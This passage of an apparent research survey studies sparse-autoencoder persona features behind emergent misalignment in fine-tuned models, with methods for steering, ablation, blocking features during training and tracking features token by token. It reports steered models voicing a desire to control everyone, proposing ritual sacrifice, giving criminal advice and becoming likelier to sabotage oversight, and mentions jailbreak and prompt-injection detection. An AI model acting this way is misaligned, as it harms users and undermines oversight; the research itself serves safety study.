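2. In the chat model, it is most active on jailbreak prompts, on the replies they produce, and on passages that users have themselves called offensive. One top example asks for a career counsellor who disregards ethics and the law.
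3. Among jailbreak prompts, those that describe a character for the model to adopt activate it more than the others do. The others include requests that present harmful advice as historical research or material for a novel.
4. Its decoder direction promotes words for killing and attack.
5. When it is steered up, GPT-4o writes like a comically evil character. Offered one wish, the steered model asks for control over everyone's lives, and its design for a religion includes ritual sacrifice to keep the followers obedient.

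The second and fourth observations would fit a feature for toxic content just as well. The third is the most informative because all its prompts are requests for forbidden output and differ mainly in whether they describe a character. But a prompt that describes a wicked character at length may simply contain more wicked text. In the fifth, the same voice and desires recur across unrelated questions.

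A further experiment helps explain why fine-tuning would strengthen such a feature. Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with #10 and measured its loss on the fine-tuning datasets. The loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Raising this feature alone thus makes bad advice about cars or health more likely. Training that rewards such advice would therefore tend to strengthen the feature, which also produces the rest of the villain's behaviour.

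### Misalignment profiles

Features can differ greatly in the kinds of misbehaviour they cause, which a single misalignment score does not show. Wang and colleagues measured what they call a misalignment profile by running steered models on a wider set of prompts, sorted by type of misbehaviour. Steering with #10 produces more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. Steering with #31 (sarcasm and satire) does produce factual errors, and #55 (sarcasm in fiction) most readily produces absurd answers. In separate tests, #10 made GPT-4o more likely to sabotage oversight and to invent answers about events after its training data ends, but not more likely to give confident answers to questions that need a tool it lacks.

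Vetter and colleagues saw similar variety in Gemma 2. On the same prompt, the three strongest features produced a fantasy of being worshipped by the whole world, a set of moral rules for men and women, and a call to mass mobilisation. Most of the effective features are linked to pursuing power and treating ethical limits as obstacles, but they do not form a single "evil persona".

None of the fine-tuned models has a profile that matches that of any single feature. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gives fewer wrong answers than the models trained on bad advice, and talks more about control and invading people's privacy. Models trained on obviously wrong advice, which tends to raise feature #55, give more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice. This match between feature and behaviour is encouraging, but it comes from one training run per dataset. Fine-tuning most likely raises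 a mixture of features that varies with the data.

### Why ablation can miss a real cause

Researchers replicating the work in Llama and Qwen ablated the ten features they had picked in each misaligned model, at layer 11 of Llama and layer 15 of Qwen. They then sampled 64 answers to each of eight questions. Misalignment fell considerably and the answers stayed coherent, but some misalignment remained in both models, so the ten features account for only part of the effect.

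Ablating one feature at a time would probably have shown much less. Danilov and colleagues found in a preliminary check that removing a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they already knew it was tied to. One of the two reasons they give is that an SAE may split a representation over several features. Suppose a model speaks as a villain whenever two features add up to more than 1.5, and each has an activation of 2. Removing either one leaves a total of 2, so the model still speaks as a villain and each feature looks irrelevant, even though removing both would stop the behaviour.

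The model stores information about the speaker at many tokens, so when an intervention removes it at one position, later layers can use attention to recover it from another. Ablation also leaves the reconstruction error in place, so anything that the SAE failed to capture remains.

If ablating a feature leaves the persona unchanged, that is therefore only weak evidence against the feature. Danilov and colleagues rely on steering for this reason, but their method can overstate a feature's role. They add twice the feature's peak activation at every token, which puts the model in a state it is unlikely to reach on its own. An effect at that strength shows that the feature can drive the persona, but it may not do so in an ordinary response.

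### Blocking features during fine-tuning

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested causation in another way, by preventing selected features from changing while a model learned from bad advice. They started with the 250 features whose activation rose most after harmful fine-tuning and the 250 that fell most. They scored candidates by how much misalignment each could add to the normal model and remove from the misaligned one, and kept 20. This procedure, called BLOCK-EM, selects features by their effect without interpreting them, so the 20 may not all be persona features.

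They then fine-tuned the normal model again with a penalty added to the usual training loss $L_{\text{SFT}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\sum_{i \in K^+} \max(0,\ z_{t,i} - z^{\text{base}}_{t,i})^2 + \sum_{i \in K^-} \max(0,\ z^{\text{base}}_{t,i} - z_{t,i})^2\Big]$$

$K^+$ contains the selected features that harmful fine-tuning raises, and $K^-$ contains those it lowers. The activation $z^{\text{base}}_{t,i}$ comes from a frozen copy of the normal model run on the same text, $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over response tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If a $K^+$ feature has activation 1 in the frozen copy and 3 in the model being trained, it adds 4 to the sum. If its activation in the model being trained is 0.5 instead, it adds nothing.

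Without the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B trained on bad financial advice gave misaligned answers to held-out prompts 40% of the time. The rate was 21% with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 2.8% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$, but at the higher value 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above layer 20, where the penalty applies, worked better. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence hardly changed.

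Penalising the same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad training data. Averaged over six fields, a penalty of 13,000 cut misalignment by 93%. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. The narrow task was to give bad advice in one field, so the models still gave bad advice there but mostly behaved normally elsewhere. Nadaf's intervention, by contrast, eliminated the narrow behaviour as well.

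Several controls indicate that the result depends on these particular features. Blocking 20 random features had no effect, and blocking the 20 with the largest changes in activation helped only partly. Randomly swapping features between $K^+$ and $K^-$ also weakened the effect. Misalignment dropped sharply once Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked about 13 features, but blocking only the three added after the first 10 had little effect. One would expect this if many features can partly substitute for one another.

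Misalignment returned with longer training, reaching a rate of about 32% after two passes through the data with $\lambda = 3{,}000$. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not returned. Freezing the layers above layer 20 did not prevent the misalignment from returning.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the source of the relapsed model's misalignment. They let the model write a response and, at each new token, replaced its layer-20 vector with the one the normal model computed for the same text. Misaligned answers disappeared, and the output stayed coherent. The relapse must therefore depend on something outside the blocked features that is already present at layer 20 while the model writes.

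A second search at that layer found 20 promising features in the relapsed model, with an average steering score of 14%, compared with 24% for the original set. Blocking a larger set of 100, which included newly found features, kept misalignment lower. Fine-tuning appears to produce misalignment most readily through the original 20, but it can also do so through other features. A monitor that tracked only those 20 could miss a model whose misalignment came from other features.

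### The random-direction control

Danilov and colleagues asked how often a meaningless direction would pass their steering test. The test uses 12 prompts: four about the assistant's identity, four that assign a role and four that request a story. Each direction is steered up and down, with three samples per prompt, which gives six groups of 12 answers. A direction passes if, in at least two groups, a language model judge finds the same effect in at least 10 of the 12 answers. They ran the test on 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaling each direction to the peak activations of real features.

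| Layer | Random directions that passed | Share of these with no distinct effect | Same share among real features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 72% | 69% | 26% |
| 17 | 60% | 77% | 26% |
| 22 | 40% | 85% | 21% |

A consistent change in the output is therefore poor evidence that a feature means anything. The judge's errors probably explain little of this, since its verdicts on real features matched a human annotator's 92% of the time. At these strengths, steering in almost any direction changes the text. Some random directions even gave it a recognisable tone, such as "melancholic" or "soft".

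None of the random directions that passed produced assistant-like effects, such as making a role-played character offer help or call itself an AI. This is the most important part of the control, but the numbers are small. Among the real features that passed, 8 of 108 had such effects at layer 9, 5 of 225 at layer 17 and 2 of 196 at layer 22. At the same rates, the random directions would have produced about 2.7, 0.7 and 0.2 cases. Finding none is mildly surprising at layer 9 and uninformative at the other two layers. If the random directions had these effects as often as the real features, there would be no cases across all three layers about 3% of the time.

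Vetter and colleagues also found that steering with random features almost never caused misalignment. Random interventions often change a text consistently but rarely produce one particular complex behaviour. A convincing test therefore requires choosing the behaviour in advance and comparing the feature's effect on it with the effects of random features.

### Character or tone

Even a feature that passes all these tests might represent a way of speaking or a subject, with the apparent character as a side effect. The "provocative" feature that Dupré la Tour and Mossing found may be an example. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% in one experiment and undue validation of users' beliefs by 40% in another. A feature for a tyrant should not also produce a flatterer, since the two characters are very different. A feature for emotional intensity could produce both, by turning an answer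 about ruling the world into a threat and mild agreement into fervent support. The steered model's aggressive, inflammatory style is also consistent with this explanation.

Other features raise the same doubt. One of the ten chosen in the Llama replication responds to requests for nonsense. When researchers steered with it and asked for a way to make quick money, the model recommended folding a paper clip 17 times to open a rift in time, which is absurd but not malicious. Grading can blur this distinction further. Wang and colleagues instruct their grader to count a harmful or evil answer as evil even when the model seems to be joking. That is sensible for safety, but it means a switch to black comedy can score the same as a switch to a malicious character.

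One reply to this objection is that characters consist partly of tone, as the "childlike" feature in Poppy the dog suggests, and that tyrants and flatterers share a "provocative" tone. This seems right, but much of the objection still stands, because a tone shared by many characters can't be used to tell which of them is speaking.

The misalignment profile of feature #10 is better evidence that it drives a persona. The model recommends crimes but remains factually accurate, as a competent villain would. A change of tone alone would not obviously have this effect. However, a feature for criminal content could produce the same profile, so the profile is stronger evidence against the tone explanation than against the content explanation.

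Nadaf's experiment addresses both tone and subject, though without an SAE. The responses were identical under the reckless and the cautious description, so neither their tone nor their subject could account for the difference in Qwen's activations. Nadaf then compared the persona directions with sets of directions built from contrasts in style and in topic. On a scale where identical sets score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.002, the persona directions scored 0.182 against style and 0.097 against topic. About 82% of the persona structure therefore lies outside the style directions, and 90% outside the topic directions.

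This is good evidence that a model can represent who is speaking separately from how the text sounds, but the separation is incomplete because the overlap with style is over a hundred times chance. Recklessness is also arguably a single trait, and nobody has shown that #10 or the "provocative" feature lies within Nadaf's directions.

A direct test would vary character and tone independently, for example by comparing a polite poisoner with a bad-tempered doctor who gives sound advice. A persona feature for villains should be more active on the poisoner, and a feature for hostile tone should be more active on the doctor. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to treat #10 as a feature for a kind of character, but "provocative" is better treated as a feature for tone. A rise in "provocative" during a response could just mean that the assistant has become heated without another character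 taking over.

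## How to record a feature through one response

Steering can show that a feature drives a persona, but not when the feature acts during a response. To find that out, a researcher has to record the feature's activation at each token, in order.

### The procedure

1. Sample a response and save the exact tokens, including the system message, the user's message and the formatting tokens between turns. Converting the finished text back into tokens can split words differently from the way the model wrote them.
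2. Run the whole sequence once through the model that wrote it, and store the residual-stream vector at the SAE's layer for every token.
3. Pass each vector through the SAE. Keep the activations of the chosen features, the projections on their decoder directions, and the reconstruction error.
4. Have a person or a grading model mark the sentence boundaries and the point where the behaviour of interest begins, without seeing the readings.
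5. Align the responses with one another. Pool the readings last, if at all.

With 4,096 entries per vector and 16 bits per number, the vectors for a 500-token response take up only about 4 megabytes. Keeping them lets a researcher later check a feature that nobody had thought of. Demir (2026) built an interactive viewer for readings of this kind in Gemma 3 27B, with one view by token and another by conversation turn.

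Step 2 specifies the model that wrote the response because another model would have a different internal state when reading the same text. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) ran the records of agents built on Llama-3.3-70B through the much smaller Gemma-2-2B as an outside monitor. This can reveal a good deal about the text, but not whether a persona feature was active in Llama while it was writing.

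It is easy to start recording one token too late. The model produces the vector at a token only after processing that token, so the vector can affect only what comes next. The feature's value at the last formatting token before the reply therefore bears most directly on the reply's first word, and recording should start no later than that token.

### Activation or projection

Step 3 produces two different readings of the same feature. The activation $z_{t,i}$ is exactly zero at most tokens. The projection is

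$$p_{t,i} = x_t \cdot \hat{d}_i,$$

the extent of the residual-stream vector along the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. It never switches off.

The projection also picks up related content. In the earlier toy example, the polite apology feature had an activation of zero but a projection of 1.12, because its direction overlaps with the one for car repair. A plot of the apology feature's projection would therefore rise whenever the conversation turned to car repair.

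A feature's activation can be zero for several reasons. In the GPT-4o SAE, for example, the encoder's value for a villain feature could stay at 3 for a hundred tokens, but the activation would be zero at any token where 64 other features had values above 3.

Luo and colleagues measured what happens to the projection after a feature fires. They define a feature's persistence after $\tau$ tokens as

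$$R_i(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+\tau,i} \mid z_{t,i}>0\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_{t,i}\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t,i} \mid z_{t,i}>0\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_{t,i}\,]}$$

If the projection averages 1 overall, 5 at tokens where the feature fires and 3 ten tokens later, then $R_i(10) = 0.5$, so half of the rise remains. In standard SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and the small model Pythia-160M, the projection stayed elevated after a feature fired, but how long varied widely between features. It fell faster in texts made by splicing together sentences from unrelated documents, so part of the lasting signal reflects the context of the whole document. A run of zero activations after a feature fires is therefore weak evidence that the signal has gone.

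Raw projections have no natural zero, which makes them hard to compare. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) therefore express the projection in standard deviations above or below its typical value. They read this value at every generated token to decide when to steer, using a direction that combines the decoder directions of several features.

Researchers should record both the projection and the activation. If the projection rises while the activation stays at zero, they should check which active features have directions that overlap with the persona feature's direction before concluding that the persona has strengthened.

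### Two firing patterns in Immersive Simulation Mode

Danilov and colleagues illustrate Immersive Simulation Mode (ISM), in which a model speaks as a character instead of portraying one, with Llama in the role of an elven archivist. When they suppressed its ISM feature, the elf introduced herself as "an expert in information management". When they amplified it, she was honoured to serve in the halls of a magnificent library. They regard the mode as spread over several features and possibly a matter of degree. In Gemma-3-4B, they tie it most clearly to two features in layer 9, №4360 and №133, which have similar effects under steering but very different firing patterns:

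| | №4360 | №133 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which it fires | 1–3% | 21–43% |
| Where it fires | mainly the newline just before the reply | continuous stretches of a character's speech |
| Ordinary assistant samples in which it fires at all | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Samples with a requested story | 100% | 100% |
| Samples that continue a story opening, with no request | 20.5% | 100% |
| Average peak when active, assistant samples | 51.5 | 68.3 |
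| Average peak when active, role-play samples | 55–70 | 202–341 |

Whether feature №4360 fires is more informative than how strongly it fires, because it is almost as strong in the few assistant samples where it fires as it is in role-play. It seems tied to the user's request for a performance, since it usually doesn't fire when the model merely continues a story. Feature №133 fires during the character's speech itself, and its strength varies much more.

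A recording that starts at the first word of the reply would often miss feature №4360 entirely. An average would often miss it too, because a feature that reaches 60 at two tokens out of a hundred and 0 at the rest has a mean of only 1.2. Feature №133 still shows up in an average, but the share of tokens where it is active doesn't show the order of the readings.

### Peaks on punctuation

Other features, like the toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found, can peak on tokens that look unremarkable. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) provide a clearer case in *From Representations to Behaviors*. They looked for personality features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B using 500 pairs of sentences per trait. Both sentences in a pair describe the same situation, but one shows how a person high in the trait reacts and the other shows how a person low in it reacts.

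Zhang and colleagues' feature for agreeableness peaks partly on words that express the trait. "Gently" was among the three strongest tokens in 18% of the agreeable sentences that activated the feature, though "and" was among them in 24%. The feature for conscientiousness peaks mostly on full stops, but it evidently responds to the meaning of the sentence that has just ended. Careless people's sentences also end in full stops, yet the feature was active in 347 of the 500 conscientious reactions and only 31 of the careless ones. After the researchers reworded all the sentences, the counts were 349 and 20.

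This may be common among features that carry context. In the SAEs that Luo and colleagues trained, the features that retain information longest are active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, and short-lived features are active more often than expected at nouns.

Sentence length can distort a feature's average activation. Suppose a feature's activation is 6 at every full stop and zero elsewhere. Its mean is 0.3 in sentences of twenty tokens and 0.6 in sentences of ten. If a character speaks in shorter and shorter sentences, the average rises even though the feature responds to each sentence equally. The maximum within each sentence stays at 6.

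### What pooling hides

The mean over tokens ignores the order of the readings, and so does the maximum, which Zhang and colleagues take over each sentence and Danilov and colleagues over each sample. The following two invented trajectories, each ten tokens long, agree on both measures:

- A: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8
- B: 8, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 8, 0

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
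| Maximum | 8 | 8 |
| Mean of first five tokens | 0 | 2.4 |
| Mean of last five tokens | 4 | 1.6 |
| Second half minus first half | 4 | −0.8 |
| Longest unbroken run of activity | 4 tokens | 1 token |

In A, the feature switches on late and keeps growing. In B, it fires at isolated tokens and is slightly weaker in the second half. Comparing the two halves of the response distinguishes these patterns, but the overall mean and maximum do not.

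The maximum also depends on response length, for the same reason that Danilov and colleagues set a higher threshold for pronouns. If firings are independent, a feature that fires at 40% of single occurrences would fire at least once in $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$ of samples with two occurrences. Anyone comparing maxima should therefore use responses of similar length.

A running average is a useful compromise, since it smooths out isolated spikes but keeps the order. Eshraghi and colleagues use one because a single reading cannot distinguish a momentary dip from a lasting drift. Applied to a feature's activation, it is

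$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,m_{t-1} + \beta\, z_t, \qquad m_0 = 0,$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly old readings fade, and the average covers roughly the last $1/\beta$ tokens. With $\beta = 0.5$, trajectory A ends at 6.1, its highest point. Trajectory B never exceeds 4.1 and ends at 2.1. In Eshraghi and colleagues' experiments, the method with a running average changed the model's behaviour most when they could steer only a small share of tokens. This suggests that recent history adds something to the current reading, although their targets were behaviours such as toxicity, not personas.

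### Aligning several responses

One trajectory is noisy, so a researcher will usually want to average many. The result depends on which tokens count as the same moment.

Alignment by token number compares responses at the same token position. It suits questions about how replies open, but it can make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose a feature jumps from 0 to 6 when another character takes over, and this happens at token 10 in one response, token 20 in a second and token 30 in a third. The average is 2 from token 10, 4 from token 20 and 6 from token 30, so the feature seems to strengthen steadily even though it changes suddenly in each response. Later positions also include only the longer responses. If characters talk for longer than the assistant does, the average at token 400 will come mostly from responses in which a character is speaking, and a persona feature will seem to rise for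 that reason alone.

Aligning responses by sentence means comparing the first sentence of one response with the first sentence of another, and so on. This works well for features that peak at full stops, but it loses any detail within a sentence.

Alignment by onset labels the first token of the behaviour as position zero in every response and counts the other tokens from there. In the example above, this recovers the jump from 0 to 6. Researchers have to identify the onset from the text, because if they define it as the moment the feature first fires, the plot will show a jump at zero whatever the feature represents. The internal change may also precede the first visible sign of a new speaker, so the tokens before the onset are as important to examine as those after it.

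### Responses longer than the SAE's training texts

Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o SAE on texts of at most 1,024 tokens. The Llama and Qwen SAEs from the replication have the same limit, which is also listed on Neuronpedia's *7-RESID-POST-AA*, the public configuration page for one of the Llama SAEs. The limit applies to the whole context, so a 700-token prompt leaves only 324 tokens for the response. The 50-token replies in Danilov and colleagues' dataset are far too short for this to matter, but it could affect similar measurements of long conversations.

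An SAE does not receive a token's position as an input, so it does not fail abruptly at token 1,025, but the vectors it reads can change as the text gets longer. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many independent directions the residual-stream vectors vary along at each position, and found that the number rises steadily through a text. An SAE that uses a fixed number of features per token therefore has to describe more variation at late positions with the same number of features. A persona feature could stop firing there because other features displaced it, or fire because the SAE is approximating something it never learned.

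It can help to plot the reconstruction error against position, since a change in a feature is suspect if the error rises at the same point. It can also help to record equally long responses in which the ordinary assistant speaks throughout. If the persona feature drifts in those too, the cause is probably length.

### Sparse autoencoders built for time

A standard SAE encodes each token separately. Its encoder receives one vector, and its training loss is a sum over tokens, so shuffling the tokens would leave the total unchanged. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that the features at one token are statistically independent of those at every other:

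$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

Real activations are far from independent, since up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector can be explained by the 500 vectors before it. A standard SAE can still detect context, because attention has already brought it into the current vector, but its training doesn't reward it for describing neighbouring tokens consistently. Lubana and colleagues also prove that when an accurate SAE has too few active features for the local variation in the vectors, it must use different sets of features for some nearly identical vectors. Some of the flicker in a persona feature's trajectory may therefore come from the SAE rather than the model.

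Researchers have proposed at least three ways to make the method account for time. They have tested these on topics, story events, dialogue and injected instructions, so their value for persona features is still unknown.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and leave the rest for local detail. An extra loss term encourages the high-level activations $h_t$ to resemble those at the previous token. For text $a$ in a training batch, its main part is

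$$-\log \frac{\exp s\big(h_t^{(a)},\, h_{t-1}^{(a)}\big)}{\sum_b \exp s\big(h_t^{(a)},\, h_{t-1}^{(b)}\big)}$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $b$ runs over all texts in the batch. The comparison with other texts prevents the trivial solution in which the high-level features never change. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAE explained 75% of the variance, about the same as standard ones. Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness by each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's own vector. The high-level features scored 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding group in an SAE without the extra term, where lower is smoother.

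Bhalla and colleagues also joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The strongest features changed clearly at the joins, though a few stayed active in later, unrelated passages. The encoder receives only the current vector, so the model's activations must still carry some signal from the earlier passages. A persona feature might likewise stay active after its character has stopped speaking. The smoothness result is less secure. Luo and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE and reproduced the Gemma scores, but on Pythia their high-level features were rougher than their low-level ones (0.18 versus 0.11). Bhalla and colleagues had found the reverse (0.09 versus 0.17).

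Lubana and colleagues split each activation vector into a part that an attention module can predict from earlier tokens and a new part, which they encode sparsely. They then separated the model's activations by frequency into a slow half and a fast half. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predicted part scored 0.75 against the slow half. Standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 against the slow half and 0.54 against the fast half. In 50 synthetic stories, the predicted part was also much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. A speaker's identity should change slowly, so it may well show up in the predicted part. But that part is dense, so it is harder to read a single labelled feature from it.

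The Persistent SAEs of Luo and colleagues give each feature its own memory. The encoder produces a sparse activation $a_{t,i}$ as usual, and the decoder receives a running state:

$$h_{t,i} = \lambda_i\, h_{t-1,i} + (1-\lambda_i)\, a_{t,i}$$

This is the running average from before, with $\lambda_i = 1 - \beta$, except that training sets a separate $\lambda_i$ for each feature to improve reconstruction. Most features were fast, and a small group were slow. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAE explained 73% of the variance, the same as a standard SAE, and the slowest 1% of features had a smoothness score of 0.03. Adding a running average to an already trained standard SAE worked less well than learning the features and their timescales together.

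The most relevant test for monitoring concerned prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on readings at the end of the suspicious passage, then applied it up to 350 tokens later. They used only failed attacks so that the classifier could not rely on the agent's later actions to detect the injection. Fast features and standard SAEs detected the injection best at the passage, but their accuracy fell towards chance further on. The slow features kept a clearer signal but were harder to interpret, with an automated explanation score of 0.79 on Gemma, compared with 0.89 for the fast features.

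A Persistent SAE's memory can make a persona seem to strengthen when the feature's activation is constant. If a feature with $\lambda_i = 0.95$ has an activation that jumps from 0 to 4 at the start of a reply and stays there, its state is 0.2 at the first token, 1.6 at the tenth and 3.7 at the fiftieth. The averaging alone produces this rise. Once the activation returns to 0, the state takes about 14 tokens to halve, or nearly 700 at the largest coefficient that Luo and colleagues allow, 0.999. The activation $a_{t,i}$ is therefore the trajectory to examine for strengthening, with the state plotted beside it.

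## How to tell whether a persona feature strengthens during a response

A persona feature's trajectory could rise because the character has gained strength, because the text has turned to a villainous subject, or because the researcher plotted only responses that ended badly. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what each one predicts.

### Three hypotheses

The three hypotheses differ on how a feature for villains would behave during a response. Under the prompt-fixed hypothesis, the prompt determines the persona before the first token of the response. Under the build-up hypothesis, the model's own words count as evidence about the speaker, so the feature strengthens as villainous text accumulates. Under the word-tracking hypothesis, the feature responds only to the phrase the model is currently writing.

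| Hypothesis | Last prompt token | During the response | Neutral sentence after villainous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-fixed | already at its full level | stays level | no change |
| Build-up | low | rises with the evidence | stays high |
| Word-tracking | low, unless the next words are already predictable | rises and falls with the content | drops |

All three could be partly true. The prompt might set the feature's starting level, the text might add to it, and the current phrase might make it fluctuate around the combined level.

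The prompt-fixed hypothesis can be tested without an SAE by sampling many responses to the same prompt. These responses differ only through random sampling, so if the prompt alone settled the character, a takeover would occur in all of them or none. If it occurs in 30 of 100, the sampled words must have made the difference. The vector at the last prompt token is the same for all 100 samples, so it could encode a 30% chance of a takeover but not which responses will have one.

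### Build-up as Bayesian updating

The persona selection model treats a language model as holding a probability distribution over characters. Suppose there are only two, an assistant $a$ and a villain $c$, and let $p_0$ be the villain's probability before the response begins. After the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_t$, Bayes' rule gives the villain's new probability $p_t$:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \sum_{k=1}^{t} \log\frac{P_c(y_k \mid y_{<k})}{P_a(y_k \mid y_{<k})}$$

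The left side is the log odds of the villain. Each term in the sum is the evidence from one token, measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A token provides 0.05 nats of evidence if the villain is about 5% more likely than the assistant to write it, a difference too small for a reader to notice.

With a prior of 1%, the log odds start at −4.6. Fifty tokens at 0.05 nats each add 2.5, raising them to −2.1, a probability of 11%. The villain becomes the more likely speaker after 92 tokens. The last column of the table shows the result if total evidence instead grows with the square root of the number of tokens, scaled to give the same total at token 100.

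| Tokens | Probability with constant evidence per token | Probability with diminishing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 11% | 26% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 150 | 95% | 82% |

Real evidence would arrive much less evenly. In the samples that Danilov and colleagues print, Gemma's replies as a janitor and as a robot open with a stage direction in brackets. Suppose a character opens half its replies with a bracket and the assistant does so once in a thousand. A single bracket then provides 6.2 nats of evidence and raises the probability of the character from 1% to 83%. The build-up can therefore finish after one token, and a plot that starts at the second token would make the character look fixed by the prompt.

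There is good evidence that models update in roughly this way on examples that someone else supplies. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant said whether it would make a given statement. The answers all fitted one persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then measured the probability that Llama would answer a new question as that persona. The log odds closely followed

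$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the steering strength, and the other four values are constants fitted to the data. The constant $b$ plays the role of the prior. The exponent makes each further example count for less than the one before, as in the last column of the table. Steering adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the examples are, which Bigelow and colleagues interpret as a change in the prior. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98.

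This shows that a model can accumulate evidence about a persona, but the evidence came from a dataset of complete exchanges. It is an open question whether the same formula describes a model reading its own tokens within one reply. The formula was also fitted to averages over many contexts, so it may describe individual responses less well.

### The selection effect

The rise from 1% to 95% describes a response in which the villain's words keep coming. The average over all responses behaves differently. If the model samples from its own mixture of characters, the probability of token $y$ is

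$$M_t(y) = p_t\,P_c(y) + (1-p_t)\,P_a(y)$$

and Bayes' rule changes the villain's probability to $p_t P_c(y)/M_t(y)$ when $y$ appears. Averaging over the tokens the model might sample gives

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}] = \sum_y M_t(y)\,\frac{p_t\,P_c(y)}{M_t(y)} = p_t \sum_y P_c(y) = p_t.$$

The average does not move. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

For example, suppose the villain persona has a probability of 10% and the assistant persona 90%, and the next word is either a sneer or something polite. The villain sneers 80% of the time and the assistant 20%, so the model sneers 26% of the time. A sneer raises the villain's probability to 31%, and a polite word lowers it to 2.7%. The average is still 10% because the polite word is much more common.

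If the villain starts with a 1% probability, that probability climbs towards 100% in about one long response in a hundred and falls towards zero in the rest. A researcher who collects only the responses where the villain takes over will see a steep rise in nearly all of them. But the model produces exactly as many villainous responses as it would if it drew a character once at the start, with a 1% chance of the villain, and that character wrote the whole text. The probability rises because the words so far are evidence of which character is writing, not because villainous words make villains more common.

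If a martingale starts at $p_0$ and cannot go below zero, its chance of ever reaching a level $h$ is at most $p_0/h$. Under calibrated sampling, the villain's probability is such a martingale, so with a 1% prior it can pass 50% in at most 2% of responses. If a tenth of responses turn villainous from that prior, calibrated sampling cannot be the explanation.

Researchers can avoid this selection bias by choosing the prompts in advance, sampling a fixed number of responses to each, and including all of them in the average. This requires many samples when takeovers are rare, since a 1% rate yields only about ten in a thousand responses. Researchers who select responses because they contain takeovers can still measure when the feature rises and whether it rises before the new voice appears, but they can't use the rise itself as evidence of feedback.

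### What would raise the average

The derivation assumes that the model samples from its own probabilities without changing them. Developers often use a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. In the sneer example, this raises the average probability of whichever character starts out more likely. A temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of a sneer from 26% to 11%, and the villain's average probability falls from 10% to 5.8%. If the villain starts at 60% instead, its average probability rises to 63%.

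Lowering the temperature can also make a rare character appear more often if its words are more predictable. Suppose a villain with a 10% probability always opens with "Ha!", while the assistant, with the remaining 90%, is equally likely to use any of 20 other openings. Each of those has a probability of 4.5%, so "Ha!" is the most likely opening. It begins a tenth of responses at a temperature of 1, but all of them at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token.

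Miscalibration is another possible cause. If the model treats each word as twice the evidence it provides, a sneering word raises the villain's probability from 10% to 64% and a polite word lowers it to 0.7%. The average probability then rises to 17%, so the model would drift towards the villain just from processing its own text.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for this kind of drift in older models, including Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they showed each model 50 random binary outcomes and had it generate more. Most models drifted no more than a Bayesian reference model would over the next 25 outcomes, but larger deviations were common over 100. When the data came from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated even on the shorter run.

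Falck and colleagues point out that small errors add up over a long text. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian updating at each step, the chance of at least one departure in 100 steps is 63%. A true average rise is therefore most likely in a long response. But their experiments concerned numbers, and drift could weaken a character as easily as strengthen it.

A feature's activation is also not a probability, so its average can rise while the average probability stays constant. Suppose an SAE feature stays at zero until the villain's probability passes 50%, then grows with it. At a 1% prior, the feature starts at zero in every response and ends well above zero in about one in a hundred, so the average activation rises.

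The average projection, by contrast, would fall. Bigelow and colleagues argue that the log odds of a concept increase linearly with the projection on its direction. In a calibrated model with a 1% prior on the persona, almost every response is the assistant's, and each token in those responses typically lowers the persona's log odds. Activation and projection plots from the same responses could therefore show opposite trends even without feedback.

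To avoid this, a researcher could convert projections into probabilities before averaging. They would use a separate set of responses to fit one curve, at a single position, that relates the projection to the chance of a takeover, then apply that curve at every position. Fitting a new curve at each position would not work, because each curve would match the overall takeover rate, making the average probability the same at every position.

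### Evidence at the start of a response

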